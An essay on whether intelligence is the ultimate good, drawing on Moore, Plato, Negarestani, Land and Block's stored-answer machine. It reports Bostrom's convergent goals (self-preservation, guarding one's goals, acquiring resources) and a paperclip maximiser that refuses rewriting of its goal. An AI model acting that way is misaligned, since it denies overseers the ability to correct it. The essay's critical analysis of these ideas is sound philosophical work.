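# Intelligence as the ultimate value, and the problem of defining it mathematically

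## What the claim says and how a definition of intelligence can be tested

Most people value intelligence for what it gets them, such as medicines, bridges and better decisions. Some philosophers and writers on technology hold that intelligence is worth having for its own sake, and a few hold that nothing else is. The idea is old in philosophy, and it has a modern form in writing about AI. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that the "dumb" matter of the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and he called this the universe's ultimate destiny. *Paperclips can't fight back*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes him, treats the spread of intelligence through lifeless matter as a fairly common ultimate goal.

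A separate line of work tries to define intelligence mathematically, usually with a measure, which is a rule that assigns a number to a system. If intelligence is what ultimately matters, a correct measure of it would define what is worth maximising. Whether this follows depends on which version of the value claim is meant and on what scores highly under the formula.

### Three claims that sound alike

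A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. At some point, the only answer left to "What's good about that?" is that it just is. In everyday examples, intelligence is usually good as a means to something else, as when a surgeon's cleverness keeps patients alive. Someone who gives intelligence final value thinks it is good even without any further benefit.

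(Philosophers often say "intrinsic" where "final" is the safer word. Christine Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness*, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), separate the two: intrinsic value rests on a thing's internal properties, and something might be valuable for its own sake because of how it relates to other things. Many measures score an agent, that is, a system that receives observations and chooses actions, by how well it would do in various surroundings. So the distinction has some bite here.)

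At least three different claims go under the heading of intelligence as the ultimate value:

- Intelligence has some final value, perhaps alongside other things. Call this the pluralist claim.
- Intelligence is the only thing with final value. This is the monist claim.
- The word "good" simply means "intelligent". This is the definitional claim.

The pluralist claim is modest, and many philosophers hold something close to it. The encyclopedia reproduces William Frankena's long list of final goods, which includes knowledge, understanding and wisdom alongside pleasure, friendship, freedom and peace. The list does not name intelligence, which raises the question of whether people value the capacity or what it produces. A formula for intelligence would give a pluralist only one term in a longer sum, with no way to weigh it against the others. Concluding that we should maximise what the formula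 defines requires something like the monist claim.

A test proposed by the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raises a problem for the monist claim. To judge whether something has final value, Moore imagined it existing entirely alone and asked whether its existence would be good. He used this idea against hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in this way. On their view, a world of pleasure with no knowledge, love or beauty is better than a world that has all of these and slightly less pleasure. Moore thought this absurd. A monist about intelligence must likewise hold that a world of intelligence without enjoyment or affection is better than a world that has both and slightly less intelligence. The monist can accept this, since the test appeals to a judgement that she may not share. One commenter on the LessWrong post raised a related objection, that a universe with diverse intelligences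 on every planet could still be worthless, because those minds might be in constant torment or might not be the kind of thing whose welfare counts.

Moore's best-known argument, the open-question argument, bears on the definitional claim. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that "good" can't be defined by breaking it into parts. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", for example, it would be pointless to ask whether it is good to desire to desire some particular thing, yet we can sensibly ask that. The argument applies easily to intelligence, because people understand and disagree about the question "this machine is extremely intelligent, but is it good that it exists?" And if "good" did mean "intelligent", "intelligence is good" would mean only that intelligence is intelligence, which can't be what anyone who argues for it has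 in mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes several objections to the argument. One is that it begs the question, because a person who defines "good" as "intelligent" already thinks that "intelligence is good" is a tautology. Another is that correct definitions can be surprising, so a question may feel open only because we don't fully understand our own concepts. The most influential objection since the 1970s grants that the two concepts differ but denies that the properties must. "Water" and "H2O" are different concepts for the same stuff, and perhaps "good" and "intelligent" are too. Moore's defenders reply that being water means being whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves chemistry to discover what that is, and that goodness leaves nothing similar to discover. Philosophers have not reached a consensus.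 But the water objection gives the definitional claim only limited support, because somebody would still have to find grounds for identifying goodness with intelligence, just as chemists had to discover that water is H2O.

The argument refutes neither the pluralist nor the monist claim. Moore distinguished "good", the adjective, from "the good", the things to which the adjective applies, and he believed that the good could be defined. His example of such a definition was "Intelligence is good and intelligence alone is good", which he used to show the form a true answer would take, without endorsing it. He also said that exposing a bad definition in Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism does not refute Bentham's view that the greatest happiness is the proper end of action. The argument does rule out establishing that intelligence is valuable by defining a word, and an equation for intelligence is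 also a definition.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named two further theses that come up constantly in this debate, both about what intelligent agents pursue. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake, could belong to an agent of almost any intelligence. If so, a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed that a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is less demanding than what some philosophers mean by "rationality".

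In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The last condition is especially relevant here because it excludes an agent that wants above all to become more intelligent.

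Bostrom's other thesis concerns convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Agents with all sorts of purposes would therefore have reason to make themselves more intelligent, though Bostrom notes exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock. If the thesis is right, minds could pursue intelligence very widely even if none of them valued it for its own sake.

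Neither thesis is about what is good. A monist could accept both and conclude that intelligence, the only thing of final value, often belongs to agents who care only about sand. Some monists reject orthogonality, including the philosopher Nick Land, who argues that intelligence is its own purpose. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a forum post, raises a difficulty for both those who accept orthogonality and those who reject it. The thesis is only as clear as the terms "intelligence" and "final goal", and it is hard to say what the final goals of a mouse brain are, for example.

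### Why anyone would want a formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter write in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", and that the problem is worst for artificial systems very unlike humans. They collected experts' informal definitions, extracted the common features and turned these into an equation that scores an agent by the reward it would earn across all computable environments. Hutter later argued in *To create a super-intelligent machine, start with an equation*, published in The Conversation, that a mathematical definition of intelligence is crucial to developing super-intelligent machines, and he credited this approach with software that learned to play Pac-Man from scratch.

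People who think intelligence has final value have two more reasons to want a mathematical definition. A formula would let them judge whether a future with one enormous mind is better than a future with a billion moderately clever ones. It would also expose hidden disagreements. Two people who sincerely say that intelligence is the point of the universe may find, once each writes down an equation, that they rank those two futures in opposite orders.

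A formula can work as a description and still fail as a target. A vocabulary test describes schoolchildren's verbal ability tolerably well, because children who know many words have usually read a lot. But if raising the score becomes the goal, the easiest way to do it is to memorise a dictionary. A description only needs to be roughly right about the systems people actually meet. Maximising a target leads to whatever scores highest, so the formula has to be right about those cases, which are usually the ones its inventor had least reason to examine. Armstrong draws a related distinction between a utility function (a numerical scale of how desirable outcomes are) that programmers give to a machine as its instructions and one that only summarises the preferences an agent already has.

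### The stored-answer machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the classic case of a system that would score high on a test of intelligence without being intelligent. Block argues against a view inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. On the most careful version of that view, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

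Block then describes a machine with this capacity. Programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions make sense. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. The judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine's replies are all sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in them came from the programmers.

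The obvious objection is that the machine would be too big to build. Block supposes 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his opponents were saying what intelligence is. That reply seems fair against a definition, but feasibility matters much more for a formula that somebody means to maximise, because a maximiser can only produce things that can exist.

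Many tests, however, are small enough to pass in practice with a table of stored answers. If each question is 20 bits long, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible questions, and a table with an answer to each one passes the whole test. At one byte per answer, the table takes up about a megabyte. Each extra bit of question length doubles the table, so 300-bit questions would need around 2 × 10^90 entries, and nobody could build a table that large. The difficulty of the questions doesn't affect the table's size, and once someone has supplied the answers, a deep theorem is as easy to look up as a sum.

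A table like this is a trivial maximum, meaning something that scores at or near the top of a measure although nobody would call it highly intelligent or valuable. Block concluded from his machine that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner workings. Block also considers a repair based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It would count sensible replies as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. He answers that this condition concedes his point about inner workings, and that human brains might fail it too if they merely postpone the explosion for long enough to get by. The idea of a trivial maximum does not depend on this dispute, because Block and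 Ben-Yami agree that the machine is not intelligent.

### Four questions for any measure

The Turing Test makes a convenient trial case for the questions that any proposed measure has to face.

1. Does it rank clear cases correctly? An adult human should come out above a toaster. The Turing Test manages this, but it stumbles on simple chatbots: Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, two hundred lines of code by Block's account, was good at fooling people in short conversations. Passing this check is weak evidence anyway, since rival formulas tend to agree on the cases that everyone thought of beforehand.

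2. Does it smuggle in a goal or a value? Block points out that human judges might mark down an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, in which case the score partly reflects the judges' tastes. The problem is sharper for a measure built on reward, because someone has to choose what earns the reward. If the choice does the real work, then whoever maximises the score is maximising the chosen goal, and the claim that intelligence alone matters has dropped out of the picture.

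3. What scores highest on it? For a Turing Test of fixed length, the stored-answer machine does as well as anything could. A monist who adopts a measure has to look at the thing in first place and be willing to call it the best there could be.

4. Does it rank whole worlds, or only single agents? The Turing Test grades one respondent at a time, and most measures of intelligence do something similar. The value claim is about outcomes, and an outcome may contain billions of minds or one. Getting from scores for agents to a score for a world takes a further rule, and the formula for intelligence does not supply it. If the rule is to add the scores up, a vast number of barely intelligent systems can outrank a few brilliant ones. If only the highest score counts, everybody except the cleverest agent is irrelevant. Averaging has the consequence that a world improves when its duller inhabitants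 die.

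## Plato and Negarestani on intelligence as the good

Some people in ancient Athens already held that intelligence alone is good. In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates says that most people take pleasure to be the good, while more refined people take it to be intelligence or knowledge. He dismisses both views within a page, objecting that defenders of the second argue in a circle. Reza Negarestani, a contemporary philosopher who connects intelligence with Plato's idea of the Good, may do something similar.

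### The circle in the *Republic*

Someone who calls knowledge the good has to say what the knowledge is about. In *Metaphors to Think by*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue, Sean McAleer points out that knowledge is always about something, as when farmers know how to farm and doctors know how to heal. The circle runs as follows.

1. The good is knowledge.
2. Knowledge always has an object, so the good must be knowledge of something in particular.
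3. Not just any object will do (a man who has counted the tiles on every roof in Athens knows a great deal), and the only one the defenders can come up with is the good.
4. So the good is knowledge of the good, an answer that makes sense only to people who already know what the good is.

McAleer adds that the answer leads to a regress. If the good (G) is knowledge of the good (K(G)), then G = K(G). Replacing the G on the right with K(G) gives G = K(K(G)), then G = K(K(K(G))), and so on without ever reaching an object. Some equations with the unknown on both sides do determine its value, such as x = x/2 + 1, whose only solution is 2. But a solution to G = K(G) would be a piece of knowledge whose only object is itself, and it is hard to see what a person who had it would know.

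A defender could avoid the circularity by specifying what the knowledge is about without using the word "good", for example by saying that the good is knowledge of mathematics. She would then have to explain why knowing mathematics is better than knowing about roof tiles, and the answer "because it matters more" relies on a standard of value other than knowledge. She could instead count all knowledge as equally good, but then knowledge of roof tiles and a poisoner's expertise would be as good as knowledge of medicine. Socrates rejects hedonism because even hedonists admit that some pleasures are bad. McAleer thinks that some knowledge is presumably bad too, though Socrates doesn't press the point.

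She could also follow Bostrom and define intelligence as skill in reaching ends, whatever they are. That definition isn't circular, because it doesn't mention the good. For the same reason, it doesn't specify which ends are worth reaching, and she would need a separate argument that this skill is the good.

Moore's distinction between goodness and the things that are good allows another reply. Perhaps the only good thing is an understanding of what goodness is. "Good" then means something different each time it appears, and McAleer's substitution fails. (Shorey notes that the Greek has no "the" before "good" when Socrates repeats his opponents' answer, though he thinks this doesn't matter.) But anyone who gives this reply must still explain what goodness is, which is what Socrates was asking.

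Socrates doesn't supply one either. He says he lacks the knowledge and compares the good to the sun, which makes sight possible and is also something we see. In the same way, the good makes knowledge possible and is something we can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics* describes the Form of the Good, Plato's name for goodness itself, as the ultimate source of all being and knowledge. On this picture knowledge depends on the good, but a monist about intelligence needs the reverse. Socrates even says that perfect knowledge of everything else would be useless without knowledge of the good. Shorey reads his silence about its nature as a "deliberate refusal to confine in a formula" something that needs a whole book or a symbol. That should discourage anyone hoping for an equation, although it is only evidence that Plato didn't have one.

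### A life of intelligence without pleasure

Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925) discusses the same two candidates at length. Philebus holds that pleasure and enjoyment are the good for all living things. Socrates answers that wisdom, thought, memory, right opinion and true reasoning are better for every creature capable of them. Katja Vogt points out in *Rethinking the Contest Between Pleasure and Wisdom* that although the dialogue is an inquiry into the good, its speakers treat this as a question about which life is best for human beings. Their conclusion about human lives might not apply to other minds.

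In Plato's dialogue, Socrates gets Protarchus, who has taken over Philebus's side, to agree that the good must be complete and sufficient, and that every intelligent being that knows of it must want it. They then use these criteria to test a life of pleasure without intelligence and a life of intelligence without pleasure. If the life of pleasure needs anything more, pleasure is not the good, and the same applies to intelligence. In modern terms, adding something else to a life that already has the good can't make that life better.

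Socrates first considers a life of pleasure without intelligence. In such a life, he argues, you wouldn't know that you were enjoying yourself, remember yesterday's pleasures or be able to work out how to get tomorrow's. You would be living the life of an oyster. Protarchus has no reply. Socrates then describes someone with wisdom, knowledge and a perfect memory of everything, but with no pleasure or pain, "great or small". Protarchus says that neither life seems desirable to him or, he thinks, to anyone else, and that everybody would prefer a life combining pleasure and intelligence.

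This case is harder for the monist to answer than Moore's comparison of worlds, where gaining enjoyment meant losing a little intelligence. Here the intelligence is already complete, and adding pleasure would take none of it away. The monist must still say that the pleasure would improve nothing. A formula that counted only intelligence would give the joyless life and the combined life the same score.

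But the two halves of the argument aren't equally good. Socrates explains in detail what the oyster is missing, but his only evidence against the life of pure intelligence is Protarchus's reaction, and a monist may reply that Protarchus has a human attachment to pleasure. When Philebus says that Socrates's own candidate, intelligence, has failed too, Socrates accepts this for his own mind, but adds, "not so, I believe, the true mind, which is also divine". Later he suggests that a life of thought without enjoyment or distress may be the most divine of all, and Protarchus agrees that gods probably feel neither. Anyone who hopes for a superintelligence that feels nothing could start from this exception, though Socrates says little in support of it beyond remarking that pleasure and pain would be unfitting in a god.

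In his 1975 translation of and commentary on the *Philebus*, J. C. B. Gosling finds it hard to imagine a real hedonist defending the oyster's life, since hedonists can value intelligence for the pleasures it brings. He thinks Plato may have set up such an extreme contest to show what follows from taking "the good life is a pleasant life and no more" literally. A lover of intelligence can similarly value pleasure for keeping thinkers at their work. This defence doesn't help her much, since she would still have to say that the pleasure adds nothing when thinkers would keep working without it.

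Gosling adds that Protarchus may have been judging an impossible life. Nobody can have the pleasure of doing geometry without doing geometry, and Gosling considers it debatable whether Plato also thought that nobody can do geometry without having that pleasure. If Plato did, a life full of geometry but without pleasure could not exist.

### Third place

Having ranked the combined life first, Socrates asks which ingredient deserves more credit for it. He divides everything into four classes: things that vary by degree without any fixed amount, such as hotter and colder; the numbers and proportions that fix an amount; mixtures of the two; and whatever causes the mixing. Gosling illustrates the idea with a melody, which consists of sounds but is tuneful because of the proportions between them. Pleasure corresponds to the sounds, so its presence doesn't show that a life is good, just as the presence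 of notes doesn't show that a tune is good.

Socrates puts intelligence in the class of causes. He argues that the fire in our bodies comes from the fire in the universe and our life must come from the universe's life, so a mind must order the stars and seasons as ours orders our affairs. Protarchus accepts this readily, in part because he finds the alternative irreverent. Readers who explain the planets' orbits by gravity have no such reason to agree. They may still accept the weaker claim that it takes intelligence to combine the parts of a life well, but this claim values intelligence as a means.

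For Plato, even the best knowledge must be combined with other kinds. His Socrates describes a man who understands the perfect, divine circle but not the circles that builders use, and Protarchus calls that state of mind ridiculous.

The final ranking, as Plato gives it, has five places:

1. Measure, moderation and fitness. ("Measure" here means the right amount. It has nothing to do with scoring systems.)
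2. Proportion, beauty, perfection and sufficiency.
3. Mind and wisdom.
4. The sciences, the arts and true opinions.
5. Pure pleasures that involve no pain, such as those that accompany knowledge.

Socrates says that neither intelligence nor pleasure is the absolute good, because neither is sufficient. He ranks a life that combines them above a life of either alone, and says that beauty, proportion and truth make the combined life good. Intelligence has more of these three qualities than pleasure does, so he ranks it far higher, calling it ten thousand times more akin to the combined life than pleasure is.

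The argument counts against monists to the extent that they trust Protarchus's preference for the combined life. Pluralists can accept the argument, because something can be good for its own sake and still leave a life incomplete.

### Negarestani's intelligence

Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher and former systems engineer, takes up Plato's Good in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He distinguishes three levels. Intelligent behaviours, such as solving problems and recognising patterns, are common in nature. Mind is the set of abilities that structure the world so that it makes sense to someone. Intelligence, in his sense, decides what to think and what to do with a mind, and can change the mind in the process, which is much more than the skill Bostrom had in mind.

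He also thinks intelligence is collective. The book's central thought experiment, summarised in Vincent Le's long review *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), concerns a robot named Kanzi. Kanzi senses a fuzzy grey thing (a monkey) moving near a black thing (a monolith) but has no concepts for either. Two other robots that can already speak make sounds about what they see. Kanzi learns to match the sounds to its own sensations, then finds that the others sometimes contradict it. Through these disagreements it learns that how things seem may differ from how they are. Negarestani concludes that intelligence requires a shared language in which speakers ask for reasons and give them.

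His case for tying intelligence to self-improvement starts from the idea that an intelligent agent has a conception of itself. That conception may be wrong. In particular, the agent may mistake an accidental feature of its own make-up for a necessary feature of any mind, as people may do with their sense that time flows. When it discovers the mistake, it has a reason to change itself. The changed agent then needs a new conception of itself, and the process repeats. Mackay draws the strong conclusion that intelligence would cease to exist if it stopped expanding.

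For Negarestani, then, improvement is part of what the word "intelligence" means, while for Bostrom it is only useful to an intelligent agent. But Negarestani's argument seems to support only the weaker claim that an intelligent agent must be *able* to revise itself, since a mathematician who is content with her mind and leaves it alone is still intelligent.

The connection with Plato is the Divided Line, the image that follows the sun in the *Republic*. Socrates divides a line into a part for visible things and a part for intelligible ones, then divides each part again. The four segments ascend from shadows and reflections, through physical objects and then mathematics, to philosophy, which examines the assumptions that mathematics takes for granted. Negarestani sees the growth of intelligence as this kind of climb. According to Le, Negarestani identifies the Good with the process by which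 we and the world become ever more intelligible.

That changes Plato a good deal. In the *Republic*, the Good exists before anyone starts climbing toward it, and the climber comes to know it at the top. When Mackay asked whether a thirst for the Good would be enough to produce intelligence, Negarestani called the question a pseudo-problem and said the first task is to work out what conditions any intelligence must meet.

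According to Le, Negarestani argues that nobody needs to fear a malevolent artificial general intelligence, because a machine that met his conditions for intelligence could revise its ideals in discussion with others. But people meet those conditions too, and some have kept terrible ideals through a lifetime of discussion. A machine that was only very good at achieving its goals would not count as intelligent by his definition, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

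### Le's defence of Land

*Intelligence and Spirit* never mentions Nick Land, but Le takes him to be its main target. He counts ten objections to Land in the book and argues that Land can answer all of them. The most relevant one here is that intelligence requires language and a community. Le's counterexample, which he takes from Land, is Bitcoin. Its shared ledger automatically distinguishes genuine payments from attempts to spend the same coin twice, without anyone debating the matter. If that is intelligence, then reasoning in language is only one kind of intelligence among many, and Negarestani would be clinging to a fixed image of the human, as he accuses his opponents of doing.

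The example is weak because the ledger applies a rule that people wrote and answers only the narrow question of whether a coin has been spent twice. It can't show whether the person who spent the coin had stolen it. Le does better with connectionism, the approach in which complex behaviour emerges from many simple linked units without explicit symbolic rules. Today's leading AI systems are roughly this sort of network, so a system evidently doesn't need built-in rules of argument to do impressive things. Negarestani could reply that the best-known of these systems learned from vast amounts of human conversation and writing.

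Le also objects that a community of reasoners can't be as free to choose its norms as Negarestani thinks, since it needs intelligence to act on any norm it chooses. This is Land's argument that to want anything is also to want intelligence. Le says Negarestani sides with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in separating what a mind is from what it ought to pursue. Negarestani does insist on this separation, but it is in tension with his own view, because he seems to go from saying that intelligence is something that revises itself to saying that it ought to better itself.

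### Whether Negarestani escapes the circle

In the interview, Negarestani says that intelligence always answers to three kinds of intelligibility: theoretical, practical and axiological (concerning values). An agent that accumulated facts without grasping the difference between facts and values couldn't function as an intelligence. Being intelligent, for him, therefore partly consists in being able to judge what is good. Defining the good as intelligence then raises Socrates' old problem of circularity, because the good would partly be an ability to recognise the good. Leaving values out of the definition of intelligence would remove the circularity, but it would leave only the problem-solving that Negarestani refuses to call intelligence.

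Defining intelligence as self-improvement runs into the same problem. Suppose an agent can change itself to become either better at proving theorems or fairer to others. It needs a standard to judge which change is the improvement. If the standard is whichever change makes it more intelligent, and intelligence is whatever improves itself, the definition is circular. If the agent uses any other standard, that standard determines what counts as better, which was meant to be the role of intelligence.

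Intelligibility might be that standard, since Le presents the Good as the world's becoming more intelligible. But intelligibility alone is trivially maximized by an empty universe, which has nothing in it to understand. Negarestani would surely object that intelligence is also supposed to enrich reality, and an empty universe is about as poor as a universe can be. But "enrich" means to make better or fuller in ways that matter, and he would have to say which ways matter.

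Negarestani has a more promising reply, which draws on the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher he admires. Carnap wanted philosophers to gradually replace vague concepts with more exact ones. On this approach, a community starts with rough ideas about what is good, then criticises and revises them, and never needs a finished definition. Something similar happened with temperature. People built the early thermometers guided only by their sense of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that sense.

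This is a reasonable account of how people learn about value, but it gives up the claim that intelligence defines the good, because the community always judges its revisions by values it already holds. Two communities that began with different values could both revise them carefully and still end up far apart. Thermometer makers could check their instruments against melting ice and boiling water. Negarestani would need a comparable standard for values, and that standard would have a better claim than intelligence to define the good.

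## Nick Land's argument that intelligence is its own purpose

Negarestani needed a standard for deciding which changes to a mind are improvements. Nick Land, the British philosopher whom Le defends against Negarestani, thinks competition provides one. On his blog *Xenosystems*, Land argued that minds devoted to becoming more intelligent will beat minds devoted to anything else, and that we should want them to. The blog was part of neoreaction, a loose group of right-wing writers who reject democracy and egalitarian politics.

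Land argues that intelligence already has a purpose, which is to become more intelligent. He rejects the idea that a mind gets its purpose from somewhere else and uses its intelligence only to carry that purpose out. He calls people who believe this orthogonalists, after the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, and objects that they make values "transcendent in relation to intelligence".

### The argument in seven steps

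The posts are short and polemical, and Land doesn't lay out his reasoning in order. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. Staying alive, acquiring resources and becoming more capable help an agent with almost any goal.
2. Nature has only ever produced final goals by enlarging instrumental ones.
3. So these generally useful aims are the only real purposes there are.
4. Becoming more intelligent is the most important of them, because it makes an agent better at all the others.
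5. A mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind that serves some outside goal.
6. So advanced minds will come to pursue intelligence for its own sake.
7. We have no better guide than intelligence to doing the right thing, so we should want this too.

Land calls the resulting policy intelligence optimisation, which means treating the growth of intelligence as the guide to action.

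Step 1 is common ground. These are Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, which Land takes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Land goes much further when he writes that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His reason is step 2, which in his own words is that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". ("Terminal" is another word for final, and hypertrophy is overgrowth.)

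Sugar, for example, gave our ancestors energy, so those who liked sweet things tended to survive. Today people eat dessert because they enjoy it. Something similar may be true of sex, curiosity and parental love.

But even if all final goals arose like this, step 3 doesn't follow. Someone on a diet may still long for cake, and couples who use contraception still want sex. These desires evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce. They still move people to act when they no longer serve those ends, so they seem to be real purposes. Land's premise about where final goals come from therefore doesn't settle which final goals exist, which is the subject of step 3. He could reply that selection will eventually remove desires that no longer help survival or reproduction. His argument would then depend entirely on the competition in step 5, and the claim about origins would be unnecessary.

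Step 2 faces a further difficulty because engineers could try to give a machine a goal that never helped anything to survive. Land thinks they would fail. In "Stupid Monsters", he argues that an advanced intelligence must act on itself, examining its values as well as its methods, and so wouldn't keep a silly goal. He points out that humans evolved under natural selection without coming to care about maximising their genes, and that Moses's commandments were little more successful at setting human goals. Yudkowsky also uses the evolutionary example, as a reason to expect that people will find it hard to give an AI the goals they intend. Both may be right about that difficulty, but the failure of one goal doesn't mean that intelligence will replace it. Humans who stopped short of maximising their genes took up religion, football and gardening, and only some of them took up thinking for its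 own sake.

Land also sees means turning into ends in modern economies, where accumulating resources has become a goal in itself. The blogger Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, explains that orthogonalists resist this reversal because they believe economic activity should serve something higher. They then have to say what the highest end is, and why. That is a fair demand, but failing to meet it wouldn't show that the means is the highest end. Someone who started saving for a house and now loves his bank balance for its own sake has also turned a means into an end, and most people think he has made a mistake.

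### The pill

Up to step 6, the argument is a prediction about what minds will want. Land begins to argue that we should want intelligence ourselves in the post "Intelligence and the Good". He admits that intelligence is "problematic" and "scary", but he thinks that people who notice their own stupidity can either accept it or try to escape it, and he prefers the second. He writes that even a confused struggle towards more intelligence is "immanently 'good' (self-improving)", and that if it weren't, we might as well give up.

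"Immanently" means by a standard found within the process. If "good" here only means "self-improving", the claim is open to Moore's objection to proving value by definition. Unlike Negarestani, Land has an account of improvement, because he elsewhere defines intelligence as the production of local order, but one can still ask what is good about order. His remark about giving up is more persuasive. Anyone trying to work something out, including whether intelligence is good, has to prefer thinking well to thinking badly, but they prefer it because they want the answer.

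"Will-to-Think" presents the choice as a dilemma. To explain why agents would protect their final goals, AI theorists sometimes imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change what he wants, perhaps radically, in ways he can't anticipate. He could follow the reasoning behind these changes only after taking it. For Land, wanting the pill is the will-to-think, and refusing it means putting one's present values above thought. Land then asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He claims that any answer other than no is self-contradictory and has never lasted in practice.

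A LessWrong commenter on the essay replied that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways of becoming more intelligent and choose the one least likely to overturn his values. He could first try to settle some metaethics, to better understand what it would mean to preserve or corrupt a value. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct philosophical conclusions, and only then apply them to his own values.

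Jessica Taylor, a writer on AI and philosophy who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the pill was never realistic. She took the point to be that this careful study would itself change Gandhi's values, since thinking makes people smarter and changes what they want. The critic wasn't convinced, because some people think about metaethics, conclude that there are no moral facts and decide to keep the values they already have. They may be overconfident, but nobody has shown that correct thinking would force them to change those values.

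A defender of Land offered some evidence that more intelligence changes values in a particular direction: curiosity seems to increase along with intelligence from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human. This is suggestive, but the animals all come from one evolutionary history, and a human chose the examples and put humans at the top. The comparison can't show what a mind built in some other way would care about.

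The dilemma also fails to distinguish two ways of trusting intelligence. A patient may trust a brilliant surgeon completely about how to do an operation and still insist on deciding whether to have it. Gandhi may likewise trust a more intelligent version of himself to find the truth without trusting what that version would want.

It also matters how the pill changes his values. If it changes them only by letting him see good arguments, refusing it does look like a kind of cowardice. But if it also has side effects on his emotions, it might make him both brilliant and cruel, and his brilliance would be no reason to welcome the cruelty. Land says the changes come from thinking, but Gandhi can't check this in advance.

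Even the favourable version of the argument gives intelligence only instrumental value. Land asks what we should trust as a guide to doing the right thing, and a guide is valuable because of where it leads. If a more intelligent Gandhi would judge more accurately whether violence is ever justified, then there is a truth about the matter and his intelligence is valuable for finding it, so knowledge depends on the good, as it does in Plato.

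Finally, Land argues that we can't agree to think about whether to comply with the will-to-think "without already deciding". On this view, anyone who argues with him is thinking, and so has taken his side. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic that returns to Negarestani's earlier essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" to confront Land, may be referring to arguments like this when it warns about a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". But using thought to answer a question doesn't commit a person to wanting as much thought as possible. She can think hard about whether to keep working tonight and decide to go to bed.

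Taylor would take the pill. She thinks that values people have thought about are better than values they haven't, and that freezing our current values would be stupid because we barely know what they are. But her position is closer to the pluralist claim than to Land's, because she also thinks the will-to-think is compatible with other values, such as wanting friends, as long as those values also motivate thinking.

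### Could a mind keep a simple goal?

Even if Land is wrong about what we should want, he could still be right that advanced minds will end up wanting intelligence. The standard counterexample is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Land thinks such a thing would be too stupid to be a superintelligence.

Taylor doubts that he has shown this. In theory, an agent can keep its goal and its intelligence in separate places. Decision theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility:

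EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) measures how much the agent wants it. A more intelligent agent has better probability estimates and finds better actions to consider. The formula doesn't require U to measure anything lofty, so U(o) could be the number of paperclips in *o*, at least if that number has an upper limit.

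Such an agent can also reflect on its goal. Suppose it considers rewriting itself to value intelligence instead. It predicts that it would make 10^20 paperclips if it stayed the same and only a million if it were rewritten. It needs some standard to judge the change by, and its only standard is its current goal of making paperclips, so it decides against the change.

Land would reply that the formula describes an ideal and that real minds aren't built like it. Taylor has some sympathy for this. She thinks a good approximation of a paperclip maximiser is probably possible in theory, but is less sure that anyone could build one or that one would arise among competing agents. In one case she describes, it would be hard to tell who was right, because a paperclip maximiser and an AI that cares about people would both want to turn much of the Earth into computers, harvest the Sun's energy and send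 probes across the galaxy. They might agree for the first million years or so and differ only about what to do with the resources they gained.

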